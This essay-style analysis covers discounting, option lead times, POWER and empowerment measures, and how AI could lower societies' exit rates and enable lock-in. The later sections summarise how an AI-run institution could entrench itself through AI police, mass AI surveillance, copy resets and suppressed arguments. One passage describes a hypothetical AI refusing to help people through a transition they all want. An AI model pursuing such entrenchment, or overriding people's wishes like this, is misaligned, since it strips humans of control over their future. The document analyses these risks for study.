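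However, $\gamma_h$ has more effect than it first appears to. Heitzig and Potham square each capability (or raise it to another power above 1) before adding it up, to favor reliable outcomes. Discounting reduces a capability in the same way uncertainty does, so squaring also doubles the effective discount rate. In the earlier comparison between one goal in 10 years and three in 100, the ranking would then reverse at 0.6% a year instead of 1.2%.

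The discount factor $\gamma_h$ also influences how cautious the system is about irreversible acts. In one example, a person gives the wrong order with probability $\epsilon$, and the system decides how many times in a row the person must give the same order before it obeys. When $\gamma_h$ is close to 1, the best number is about $\ln(1-\gamma_h)/\ln\epsilon$. If the person errs one time in ten and the mean horizon is 100 steps, this number is 2. With a mean horizon of a million steps, it is only 6, so a much more patient system need not be much slower to act.

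Two of the axioms concern time. Impatience requires that moving power from a later step to an earlier one makes the total larger, which forces $\gamma_r$ below 1. Delay invariance requires that the ranking of possible futures stays the same if every capability shrinks by the same factor, as would happen if all goals took ten years longer to reach. Along with the other axioms, delay invariance leads to the exponential form of the total. Heitzig and Potham also choose a decision rule that depends only on differences in bits. They conclude that the system has a reason to avoid disempowering humans even in the far future.

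Delay invariance covers a delay that affects all goals alike, but not harm that begins later, which $\gamma_r$ still discounts. Suppose humanity's combined power is 10 bits and would stay there forever, but one action would permanently reduce it to zero after some delay. The table shows how much that action lowers $L$ when $\eta$ is 1.

| When the loss begins | $\gamma_r$ at 3% a year | $\gamma_r$ at 0.1% a year |
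|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| In 100 years | 5.8 bits | 9.9 bits |
| In 300 years | 0.19 bits | 9.6 bits |

If the system averaged discounted bits, a loss starting in 300 years would lower the average by 0.0014 bits at a 3% discount rate. The exponential form raises the loss to 0.19 bits, about 140 times as much, because it gives a year with no power 1,024 times the weight of a year with 10 bits. That is still a weak deterrent against permanently disempowering everyone. Raising $\eta$ to 2 makes the loss 7.2 out of a possible 20, so a strong aversion to bad periods can offset much of the discounting. But if the loss starts in a thousand years, even $\eta = 2$ makes no practical difference at 3%.

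The direction of the conclusion about the far future holds, but its strength depends on $\gamma_r$ and $\eta$, which the axioms don't fix. The impatience axiom is also hard to defend between generations, since it implies that power is better held by earlier people than by later ones merely because they are earlier. Discounting also isn't needed to keep the total finite, because Heitzig and Potham assume that the process ends after finitely many steps.

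### Reasons to discount, and what they support

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later, from the other parts of a discount rate. Those other parts reflect that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, that later benefits may be less likely to happen, and that the society may no longer exist by then. Ord reports that philosophers almost uniformly set pure time preference to zero because they see any bias towards the present as unfair, and that he usually does the same.

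The argument that we should discount because later people will be richer applies poorly to a measure of options. It justifies discounting if later generations will have so many options that one more hardly matters to them. If they are likely to have fewer options than we do (the concern with lock-in), then by the same reasoning each option they keep should count for more than one of ours.

The risk that a society ends is a much better reason to discount. Suppose the society has the same chance of ending each year, whatever it does, and that $\gamma$ is its chance of surviving the year. Then discounted reachability is exactly the probability that the society reaches the goal before it ends. The discount then describes a fact about the world and involves no bias against later people. A risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 74% chance of surviving 300 years, while a risk of 3% leaves a chance of about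 one in ten thousand.

It is less clear that the risk stays constant. If it is 1% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 33%. If it stays at 1%, the chance is about 0.004%. The forum essay *the discount rate is not zero* argues that the long-term rate is positive and hard to reduce, partly because present threats linger and partly because people can still create new ones. If that is right, most of the very distant future has little weight because society is unlikely to survive that long, whatever one believes about fairness. But a society's choices may affect its chance of survival, and a fixed discount factor can't represent this. An analyst who expects choices to matter should add the end of society to the map as an absorbing state and let actions change the probability of entering it. Discounting for the same risk as well would count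 it twice.

Lock-in also differs from extinction because a locked-in society still contains people, and the analyst wants to measure their lack of choice. If the discount rate includes the chance of lock-in along with the chance of extinction, the years after lock-in lose their weight, as if nobody were alive.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone unsure of the right discount rate should average the weights that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, for example, the weight on a future year should be the average of its weights at 1% and 5%, rather than its weight at 3%.

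| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.051 | 0.0000004 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

After ten years, both rates contribute substantially to the average weight. After 300 years, the 5% rate contributes almost nothing, so the average is half the weight at 1%. The equivalent rate keeps moving towards 1% as the delay grows. Averaging the two rates first would give 3% and a weight of 0.00014 at 300 years, about 180 times too small.

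The argument is soundest when the discount rate is a risk of extinction. The average weight on a future year is then the society's overall chance of surviving to that year. The falling rate also makes sense because survival is evidence of a lower risk. After a society has lasted a century, the probability that it faced the lower risk all along has risen from 50% to 98%.

The case for averaging discount weights across possible rates is weaker when the uncertainty is about ethics. Survival gives no evidence about the right rate of pure time preference, and a person unsure which of two moral views is right doesn't have to average the weights they imply. The average also depends heavily on the lowest rate included. If there is a 1% chance that the right rate is zero, the average weight never drops below 0.01, and at a thousand years almost all of it comes from that possibility.

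Governments use declining discount rates. The UK Treasury occasionally revises the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending. The 2022 edition has the following schedule.

| Years ahead | Yearly rate | Weight at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 0.36 |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 0.094 |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 0.027 |
| 126–200 | 2.0% | 0.0062 |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | 0.0014 |
| 301 onwards | 1.0% | |

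At year 300 the weight is about 42 times what a constant 3.5% rate would give, but still only about 0.14%. The schedule is for the costs and benefits of public projects, and it does not imply that political options should be discounted at the same rate.

A fixed schedule like this one also causes a problem for long plans, because each generation starts again at the top of the table. Suppose a society can use a reserve in year 300 for a benefit of 0.85, or wait until year 310 for a benefit of 1. Today's planners discount that last decade at 1% a year, so they value the later benefit at 0.91 as of year 300 and prefer to wait. Their successors in year 300 discount the same decade at 3.5% a year, value the later benefit at 0.71, and spend the reserve immediately. If today's planners count the year-310 option as open, they are assuming their successors will wait, but successors who use the same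 table would not.

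## Options that take generations to open

Discounting gives a very late option a small weight, whereas a cut-off can give it none. An option's lead time is the shortest time in which a society can go from starting on it to having it. Its closing date is the last date a society can start. For example, a wood of mature oaks has a lead time of more than a century, and its closing date is the day the last viable acorn dies.

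If an option takes longer to open than the horizon, no sequence of actions within the horizon can reach it. Its outcomes are therefore outside the reachable set and add nothing to the score, however many there are. Work in progress may count for something, since a young wood is a different state from an empty field, but it counts as only one extra state, regardless of how much the finished project would make possible.

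An option's closing date can pass without changing the score. Suppose an option has a lead time of 200 years and a closing date 30 years from now, and an analyst recalculates the score every year with a 100-year horizon. If nobody starts, the society permanently loses the option in year 30, but the score is the same in year 31 as in year 29. To detect the loss, the horizon has to cover the lead time, not just extend past the closing date.

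### Two societies that swap places twice

For the first 20 years, Society A has no choice about its long-run form. From year 20 it can reach any of 8 outcomes, but never more. Society B can reach any of 4 outcomes now and any of 64 from year 200. If nothing happens by chance and every outcome lasts once reached, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes a society can reach.

| Horizon | A, in bits | B, in bits | Higher score |
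|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 2 | B |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 | A |
| 100 years | 3 | 2 | A |
| 199 years | 3 | 2 | A |
| 200 years | 3 | 6 | B |
| 1,000 years | 3 | 6 | B |

An analyst unsure of the horizon might try 25, 50, 100 and 150 years and find A ahead each time. That agreement is weak evidence for A, because all four horizons are shorter than B's lead time. Scores at horizons below 200 years would be the same even if B had a million late outcomes instead of 64. Turner (2022) objects that the horizon in empowerment is arbitrary. The objection is serious here because nothing in the definition favors 200 years over 199.

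B's 6 bits are also an upper limit, because calculating empowerment for the society as a whole assumes that its generations cooperate. If the late outcomes require continuous work, eight generations of 25 years each have to carry it on. Even if each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all eight do is 43%.

### Space, recovery and reform

Settling other galaxies has perhaps the longest lead time of any option that people seriously discuss. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can currently observe. The nearest cluster of galaxies, Virgo, is 50 million light years away,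 so settling it would take at least 50 million years. Even the nearest star after the Sun, a little over four light years away, would take more than 200 years to reach at 2% of the speed of light, so a measure with a one-century horizon would count none of these destinations as reachable.

The reachable region of the universe shrinks gradually, by about one part in 5 billion each year, as roughly three more galaxies pass out of reach.

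| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our own group |

*A Map of the Universe*, an older calculation, puts the boundary at a redshift of 1.69, close to Ord's figure of 1.8. Redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light, and galaxies with a redshift above the boundary are out of reach. Both calculations assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, so their agreement is not evidence that it will. Ord warns that the limits may not apply if the standard cosmological model is wrong.

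The number of bits lost by delay depends on what counts as an outcome. If a society will choose a single galaxy to settle, it has about 34 bits of choice and loses less than a billionth of a bit by waiting a year. If it can decide separately about each galaxy, it has 20 billion bits and loses about three of them a year. Ord uses the proportional loss, by which a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of travel, the chance of success or the quality of what people achieve by as little as one part in 5 billion. Cosmology therefore sets no deadline that matters to anyone alive today. Extinction, or a permanent ban on leaving Earth, could remove the option of settling other galaxies far sooner.

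Recovery after a collapse could take centuries or millennia. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) places the establishment of agriculture about ten thousand years ago. Survivors who started again from there and progressed at the same pace would need about ten thousand years to return to today's level of development. Survivors who kept books, tools and seeds would probably need much less time, though we might already have used up the ores and fuels that are easiest to extract. With a horizon of a century, a collapse followed by a thousand-year recovery can get the same score as one with no recovery.

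Moral and institutional changes have shorter lead times. Campaigners in Britain founded a national committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire 46 years later, in 1833. The Seneca Falls convention demanded the vote for American women in 1848, and the US constitution guaranteed it 72 years later, in 1920. These intervals are upper limits on the lead times, because each change might have come sooner. But if they are close to the true lead times, a measure with a 30-year horizon would have scored both reforms at zero.

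Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D include abolition and the framing of the US constitution in a list of major efforts to shape the world. They credit the people behind these efforts with only part of the success, and say that all of the efforts had important unexpected consequences over decades or more. These efforts suggest that societies can sometimes reach an outcome two or three generations away. They are much weaker evidence that societies can choose among many such outcomes, which is the ability empowerment measures.

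Many of these options could close at once if some agent or coalition gained control over which new forces shape history. *The Choice Transition* argues that this will very likely happen, once an agent or coalition is farsighted, coordinated and concerned enough about the long term. It adds that the change would probably never be reversed and that AI may bring it about sooner. Because the essay argues from broad historical patterns, it can't give a date. If it is right, a reform that takes two centuries would survive only if whoever was in control allowed it. But better foresight and coordination would also make such reforms more achievable, since today's societies can hardly keep to a plan for two centuries.

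### Why it can pay to wait

Keeping a late option open usually means giving something up now, and the option may turn out to be worthless. Economists have a theory of when the sacrifice is worthwhile. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when people expect to learn more later, a comparison of average benefits is biased in favor of irreversible acts because it leaves out quasi-option value, the benefit of still being able to act on what one learns.

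Suppose society B can gain 10 units of benefit today by using up a resource that its late outcomes depend on. If it waits a generation to use the resource, it gains only 9. The late outcomes have a one-in-four chance of being worth 30 and are otherwise worth nothing, so their expected value is 7.5. If the society will never learn more than this, it should use the resource today.

Now suppose it will find out what the late outcomes are worth before the next generation has to decide. A quarter of the time it will keep them and get 30, and otherwise it will use the resource and get 9. Waiting is then worth

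$$\tfrac14 \times 30 + \tfrac34 \times 9 = 14.25.$$

Without the information, waiting would have been worth 9 instead of 14.25. The difference, 5.25, is the quasi-option value. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply similar reasoning to firms that can postpone an investment they can't undo. They measure the value of waiting against the best the firm could do by committing today. Here that is 14.25 minus 10, or 4.25, which is 1 less than the quasi-option value because the delay itself reduces the value by 1.

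News that arrives after the closing date can't change the decision, so it adds nothing to the quasi-option value. If the chance of learning before then is $\ell$, waiting is worth $14.25\ell + 9(1-\ell)$, which is more than 10 only if $\ell$ is above 0.19.

That condition is harder to meet when an option takes generations to open. The people who decide at the closing date won't live to see the result, so they have to judge the option by research and argument instead of experience. They must also know that the date is approaching, so someone must have kept a record of it. Sometimes people can learn what an option is worth only by trying it, and waiting then gives them no new information about its worth.

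Waiting can permanently close some options. A firm that postpones building a factory can usually still build it next year, but a society can't postpone a 200-year project for long if it must start within 30 years. If the society could easily abandon the project later, starting would keep more options open and give its successors longer to find out whether to continue. For example, later generations can cut down an oak wood they don't want, but if nobody has planted one, they would have to wait a century for a mature wood.

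Empowerment doesn't account for any of this. B's 64 late outcomes count as 6 bits whether or not anyone ever learns which are worth having.

### Losing power on the way to more

Opening a late option may also require a long period with little choice, which can lower a society's POWER. Suppose a society must choose between a Settlement and a Transition. The Settlement lets it settle permanently in the best of three states. The Transition leaves it no choices for 60 years, then lets it settle permanently in the best of 64 states.

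If rewards are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the Settlement has a POWER of 0.75 at any discount rate. In the Transition, each year without a choice brings an average reward of one half, while the best of 64 states brings an average of 64/65. With $k$ years still to go,

$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1-\gamma^k}{2} + \gamma^k\,\frac{64}{65}.$$

| Yearly discount rate | On entering the Transition | After 30 years | After 60 years |
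|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At a 3% discount rate, the Transition starts with much less POWER than the Settlement and takes 38 years to overtake it. A rule that always picks the next state with more POWER would never enter the Transition. An AI system instructed not to choose a lower-POWER state for humanity would refuse to help people through it, even if they all wanted to go. That refusal is consistent with the 3% rate, because the average goal does better in the Settlement at that rate. It is a mistake only if people care more about the future than the rate implies. Empowerment with a 30-year horizon is worse in this respect, because it assigns the Transition zero bits and the Settlement 1.58 however patient people are.

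Turner proves that without discounting, no action can raise expected POWER, so the low stretch disappears. Everything the Transition leads to then counts in full from its first day, but a system rewarded for increasing human POWER would get no reward for bringing people to the end of it.

Turner also warns that seeking POWER can be a detour, because the state with the most POWER may not be on the route to what the agent wants. POWER averages over many goals, so it can favor a long detour that does not serve a particular society's goal. If people already know that they want one of the Settlement's three states, spending sixty years to gain access to 64 others does not help them reach it.

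### Options that nobody can list

Every calculation so far starts with a list of states, and that list may omit the most important distant options. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D argue that the main forces shaping events on Earth have shifted from physics to biological evolution to culture, and that each developed without foresight of the next. They also doubt that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, is much like what people in the 1870s hoped for. An analyst in the 1870s would hardly have listed either invention as something that might shape the following century.

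A longer horizon doesn't make up for unlisted states, because the score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of listed states. If nobody had thought of B's 60 additional outcomes, B would score 2 bits at every horizon, and A would stay ahead from year 20 onward.

Adding a state called "something nobody has thought of" would raise A from 3 bits to 3.17 and B from 2 to 2.32, so A would still score higher. The extra state counts the same whether it stands for one unforeseen outcome or a million. One could also extrapolate from how often new kinds of options have appeared in the past, but there have been only a handful of changes as large as the arrival of culture, and an agent that controlled which new forces emerged could end the pattern.

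A more practical reply is to drop the list and measure things that are likely to be useful whichever options appear. Turner and colleagues proved that most possible goals favor keeping options open in certain environments, which lends this approach some support. But their proof assumes a known set of options, so it can't establish which resources would help with options outside that set.

Energy is one candidate and is fairly easy to measure. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly 100,000 times as much as the earliest civilization and a ten-thousandth of what the planet could supply. Few large projects are possible without energy, but the total is the same whether one ruler controls it or a billion people do. The value of a resource also depends on what people know. In the 1870s, for example, uranium was useful mainly for coloring glass.

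Measuring knowledge would deal with the uranium problem, but knowledge is much harder to count. Some knowledge closes options, as the design of a weapon can. A survey of scientific understanding would also miss options that people use without understanding them. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D point out that people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

The number of independent actors is a better guide to unplanned discoveries. When more groups try different things, one of them is more likely to find something new, and a single mistake is less likely to ruin them all. Ord makes the second point about civilizations spread across many stars and galaxies. But a hundred governments that copy one another are hardly independent. Having many actors can also make it harder for them to choose together, since competition can push them all towards outcomes that none of them want.

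These measures will often conflict. A world government might double the energy supply while reducing the number of independent governments to one, and there is no agreed way to weigh one change against the other. The measures are more useful as a warning, because a decision that would permanently reduce energy, knowledge and the number of independent actors probably closes off options that nobody has listed.

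A society could do well on every measure and still lose options that take generations to open, if it permitted only changes that it understood in advance. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D allow new forces after the Choice Transition, provided that someone understands and accepts them before they gain much influence. By their account, human culture began as a blind process that nobody understood, so it would have failed that test.

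## How fast societies leave a state, and how AI could change the rate

How long a founding choice or a late option survives depends on how long a society stays in its current state. The simplest way to describe this is the exit rate, the chance per year that the society leaves that state. If the exit rate is a constant $h$, the society stays for $1/h$ years on average and has a $(1-h)^n$ chance of still being there after $n$ years.

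| Exit rate per year | Average stay | Still there after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 23 years | 1.2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | about 0 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

The rate in the first row is roughly France's. France changed regime ten times between the founding of the First Republic in 1792 and 2026 (leaving out Napoleon's brief return in 1815), or about once every 23 years. A constant rate is only a rough fit, because six of the changes came in the 78 years to 1870 and three more between 1940 and 1946. The rate also depends on what counts as leaving a state. Counting only changes to or from a republic gives six, which lowers the rate to 2.6% a year.

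A constitution with a 1.25% chance of ending each year has about a 5% chance of lasting 237 years. People have written enough constitutions for a few to last that long by luck, so the survival of the United States constitution since 1789 doesn't show that its exit rate is close to zero. No historical record is long enough to establish an exit rate of one in a million a year. Anyone who claims that a future institution could last a million years therefore has to argue from what would cause it to last.

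### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. Human extinction is one example. They are especially concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. This lock-in need not be permanent, but they have in mind periods of at least millions of years.

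Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) instead describes lock-in as a point after which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires deciding who is able to make the change. If AI systems govern a society and their designers built them to dislike a certain reform, it is hard to say whether those systems are able to adopt it. The definition based on probability avoids that problem, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that it doesn't distinguish a society that has rashly fixed its current opinions from one that remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to do so because it has already thought so carefully.

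The philosopher William MacAskill considers theirs the best definition available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, he points out that the word suggests a state nobody can leave. Some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never do. Such a society has an exit rate near zero, even though a measure of what its rulers could do might be high.

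An early event can also have lasting effects on a society that keeps changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might later change completely, but the future could still differ depending on who won. The exit rate of any single regime doesn't measure this effect, because the event has a lasting influence on the range of histories the society can still follow.

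He therefore prefers the term persistent path-dependence for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

### The case that effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will matter in the very long run, because they expect later events to overwhelm its effects. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad defends a version of this view that he calls persistence skepticism: most actions have no large impact on the long-term future. He argues that for most actions, the probability of a long-term impact shrinks quickly as the size of the impact grows. If impacts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, for instance, the chance of saving more than fifty would be less than one in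 a million.

Lasting effects can also wash out of our decisions if nobody can foresee them. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models a donor who receives noisy signals about the value of a short-term project and a long-term one. The noise increases as the donor looks further ahead, and if it increases fast enough, the donor should choose by the short-term consequences. A low exit rate addresses Thorstad's kind of doubt but only part of Webb's, because a lasting effect may be as hard to predict as the result of a push in a chaotic system.

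Extinction is usually treated as an exception because it seems to have no exit. Thorstad allows that long-term benefits may have justified the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer for $70 million. MacAskill doubts that even extinction has no exit. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. If so, preventing human extinction would mainly affect who occupies our part of the universe.

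The academic field of persistence studies offers evidence on how often the effects of historical events last. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites a finding that Italian cities that were free in the Middle Ages still differ from others in civic capital (roughly, habits of trust and cooperation), despite centuries of changing regimes. It argues that values and institutions help each other persist. If so, a society's government can have a high exit rate while its culture has a low one.

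Findings of this kind are hard to interpret. Neighboring cities resemble one another for many reasons, such as soil and trade routes, so a hundred cities may provide far fewer independent cases. Effects that lasted also attract more attention than those that faded.

A finding can be sound even if much of the original influence has washed out. In the earlier example of a constitution that flips with probability 1% a year, the constitution in force after a century matches the founders' choice 57% of the time. Among 400 such societies, about 226 would match, compared with 200 by chance. A historian could detect that difference, even though the founders' influence has almost disappeared in each society.

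Some choices do last without anyone defending them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway track width. Britain settled a dispute over it with the Gauge Act of 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same width displace more than twenty others in the United States. Both countries still use it because changing it would mean rebuilding the network. Low exit rates are therefore not new, but a track width is much simpler to preserve than a government's values.

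### Why governments have fallen

Finnveden and colleagues list four forces that have made states unstable. The table gives examples of each force and the developments that they or MacAskill think could remove it.

| Force | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century | A world government, or technology that makes defense much easier than attack |
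| Aging and death | Egypt's traditional religion returned after the death of Akhenaten, the pharaoh who had suppressed it | Rulers who do not age, or AI systems with many copies |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, when people have already invented every major technology |
| Revolt | Uprisings in Paris ended two French monarchies, in 1830 and 1848 | Loyal AI soldiers and police, or citizens designed to approve of the regime |

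When several independent causes can each end a regime, their rates roughly add up. Five causes at 1% a year each give a total rate of about 5% a year, so the regime lasts 20 years on average. Removing one cause extends the average only to 25 years, and removing four extends it to 100. For a regime to last a million years on average, the combined rate must be no more than one in a million per year.

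The evidence on how much leaders' deaths change a society seems to conflict. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, because other causes would soon remove most of them. They also cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since a coup may replace a leader but keep the ideology, while an heir who takes office peacefully may abandon that ideology.

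### How AI could lower the exit rate

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes together. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In their argument, an institution stores its goals without loss, uses AI systems to carry them out, and prevents anyone else from stopping it.

A written constitution preserves words, but later readers disagree about what they mean. An AI institution could instead store a mind that can apply the institution's goals to new cases, either an emulation of a human brain or, more probably, a purpose-built AI system. Because such a mind is digital, computers can compare copies of it and repair errors.

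Repairing copies can make a founding choice last much longer. In the earlier example, keeping twenty uncorrected copies delayed its loss by only about 74 years. Suppose instead that there are 21 copies, each with a 1% chance of flipping in a given year, and that every year the majority version overwrites the rest. The choice is lost only if at least 11 copies flip in the same year. The probability of that in any given year is about $3 \times 10^{-17}$, compared with 0.03% for losing the choice with only three copies.

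The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If an event destroyed or altered all of them together once every 10,000 years on average, the exit rate would be about 0.01% a year, however many copies there were. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend storing copies all over the Earth and eventually in space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could eliminate them.

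The second step requires AI systems that faithfully pursue the stored goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that dominates the world would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. The systems would only need to be human-level, with values close to the intended ones. They could also be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban rivals.

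Faithful systems might still drift as they learn about the world. To limit this, the institution could reset them often to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

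If some argument still unsettled the copies, the institution could keep its systems from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

The third step assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power. AI systems would do all the essential work, so a strike could not bring the institution down. If necessary, one AI system could watch each person. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues put the price of computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's at about $10 an hour, or $88,000 per person per year. They report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost per person to between $290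 and $15,000. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough if the institution controlled the most destructive weapons and access to space.

MacAskill describes ways a state of society could persist without a single world power. Two countries could build their armies and police from AI systems that obey a shared treaty, if each could verify the other's systems. If defense is much easier than attack in space, settlers might hold their star systems indefinitely, so the first division of territory could last.

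### How long, and with what confidence

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a total exit rate of about one in ten million a year, which is 100,000 times lower than 1%.

Natural disasters limit how long a society can last, but they may limit an AI civilization less. Ord puts the risk that they cause extinction or permanent collapse at one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the worst asteroid impacts and eruptions threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight for years, and an AI civilization could run on nuclear power or stored energy in the meantime.

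They call the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain about those on faithful AI systems and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate completely could last that long. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they put the probability at 20% or more even on a cautious reading.

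These claims are about what would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, and they don't address whether anyone would do so. Finnveden and colleagues note that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.99% within ten thousand. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. In this comparison, a turbulent past doesn't rule out a stable future, but the comparison assumes that stable states are possible.

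### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could gradually become stable enough to last millions of years. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a government lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. If the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has a 35% chance of still existing after ten periods, or 10,230 years. After twenty periods, or more than ten million years, the chance is 12%. Its yearly exit rate keeps falling, but it will eventually lose power. If the risk of failure per period also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%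 and so on, the chance that it never loses power is 81%.

Even the government that must eventually fall is far more likely to last 10,230 years than one with a constant exit rate of 1% a year, whose chance of doing so is effectively zero. Extrapolating from the first decade would be badly misleading, because all three governments have nearly the same chance of surviving it.

MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have achieved something similar. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years in a modified but recognizable form. If the United States is the first to build superintelligence and then uses AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the framers will have shaped the very long run even though they had no means of securing it themselves.

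He also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or humans losing power to AI. A fall of a third could mean that events have a one-in-three chance of settling the future's value completely, or that they are certain to narrow the spread somewhat. If the variance falls by a third in every case, the standard deviation falls by only 18%. The estimate of a third is a personal judgment, and it doesn't translate into an exit rate for any particular state.

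### Drift, competition and revolt

Skeptics doubt that any group would stay the same for so long, even with AI. No government has ever had much control over its culture, and competition tends to spread whatever values help people gain power. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge traced human values to intense competition for survival and argued that when this pressure eases, values tend to drift at random, mostly in ways that work less well. This objection applies to a dominant institution because it would have removed the competition that might otherwise keep it effective.

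Resets and majority votes protect well against random drift, because copies that drift independently seldom drift in the same direction, but they protect poorly against an argument that persuades every copy. An institution that avoids such arguments by refusing to learn may become less able to deal with surprises, and if it halts technology too early, it may never be able to leave Earth. Finnveden and colleagues also concede that institutions willing to do philosophy might all end up with similar values, in which case only institutions that refused to do it could preserve different values.

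People's opinions could keep changing without affecting who holds power. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution with stable AI systems would have little need to censor anyone. The culture would then have a high exit rate while the government had a very low one, the reverse of the Italian cities.

Jedlička's criticism concerns the period before any institution becomes dominant. He examines scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. He argues that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss and almost none that slows it. In his view, they also leave out the interpretations, movements and conflicts through which societies usually respond to new technology, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI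 in 2023, and they rest on the assumption that much the same thing will happen everywhere. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke upheavals that could redirect its development before it arrives.

Two papers propose mechanisms that could slow a society's exit from a state. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions that deal with constant crises lose the staff who can plan ahead, and then cannot justify the cost of rebuilding that expertise. Meanwhile, AI systems that allocate resources keep applying the values they were originally given. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions, so that each slows change in the others. The slowdown is greater in networks where a few people have very many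 connections. The model can show that this feedback might lower the exit rate, but finding the size of the effect in a real society requires empirical evidence.

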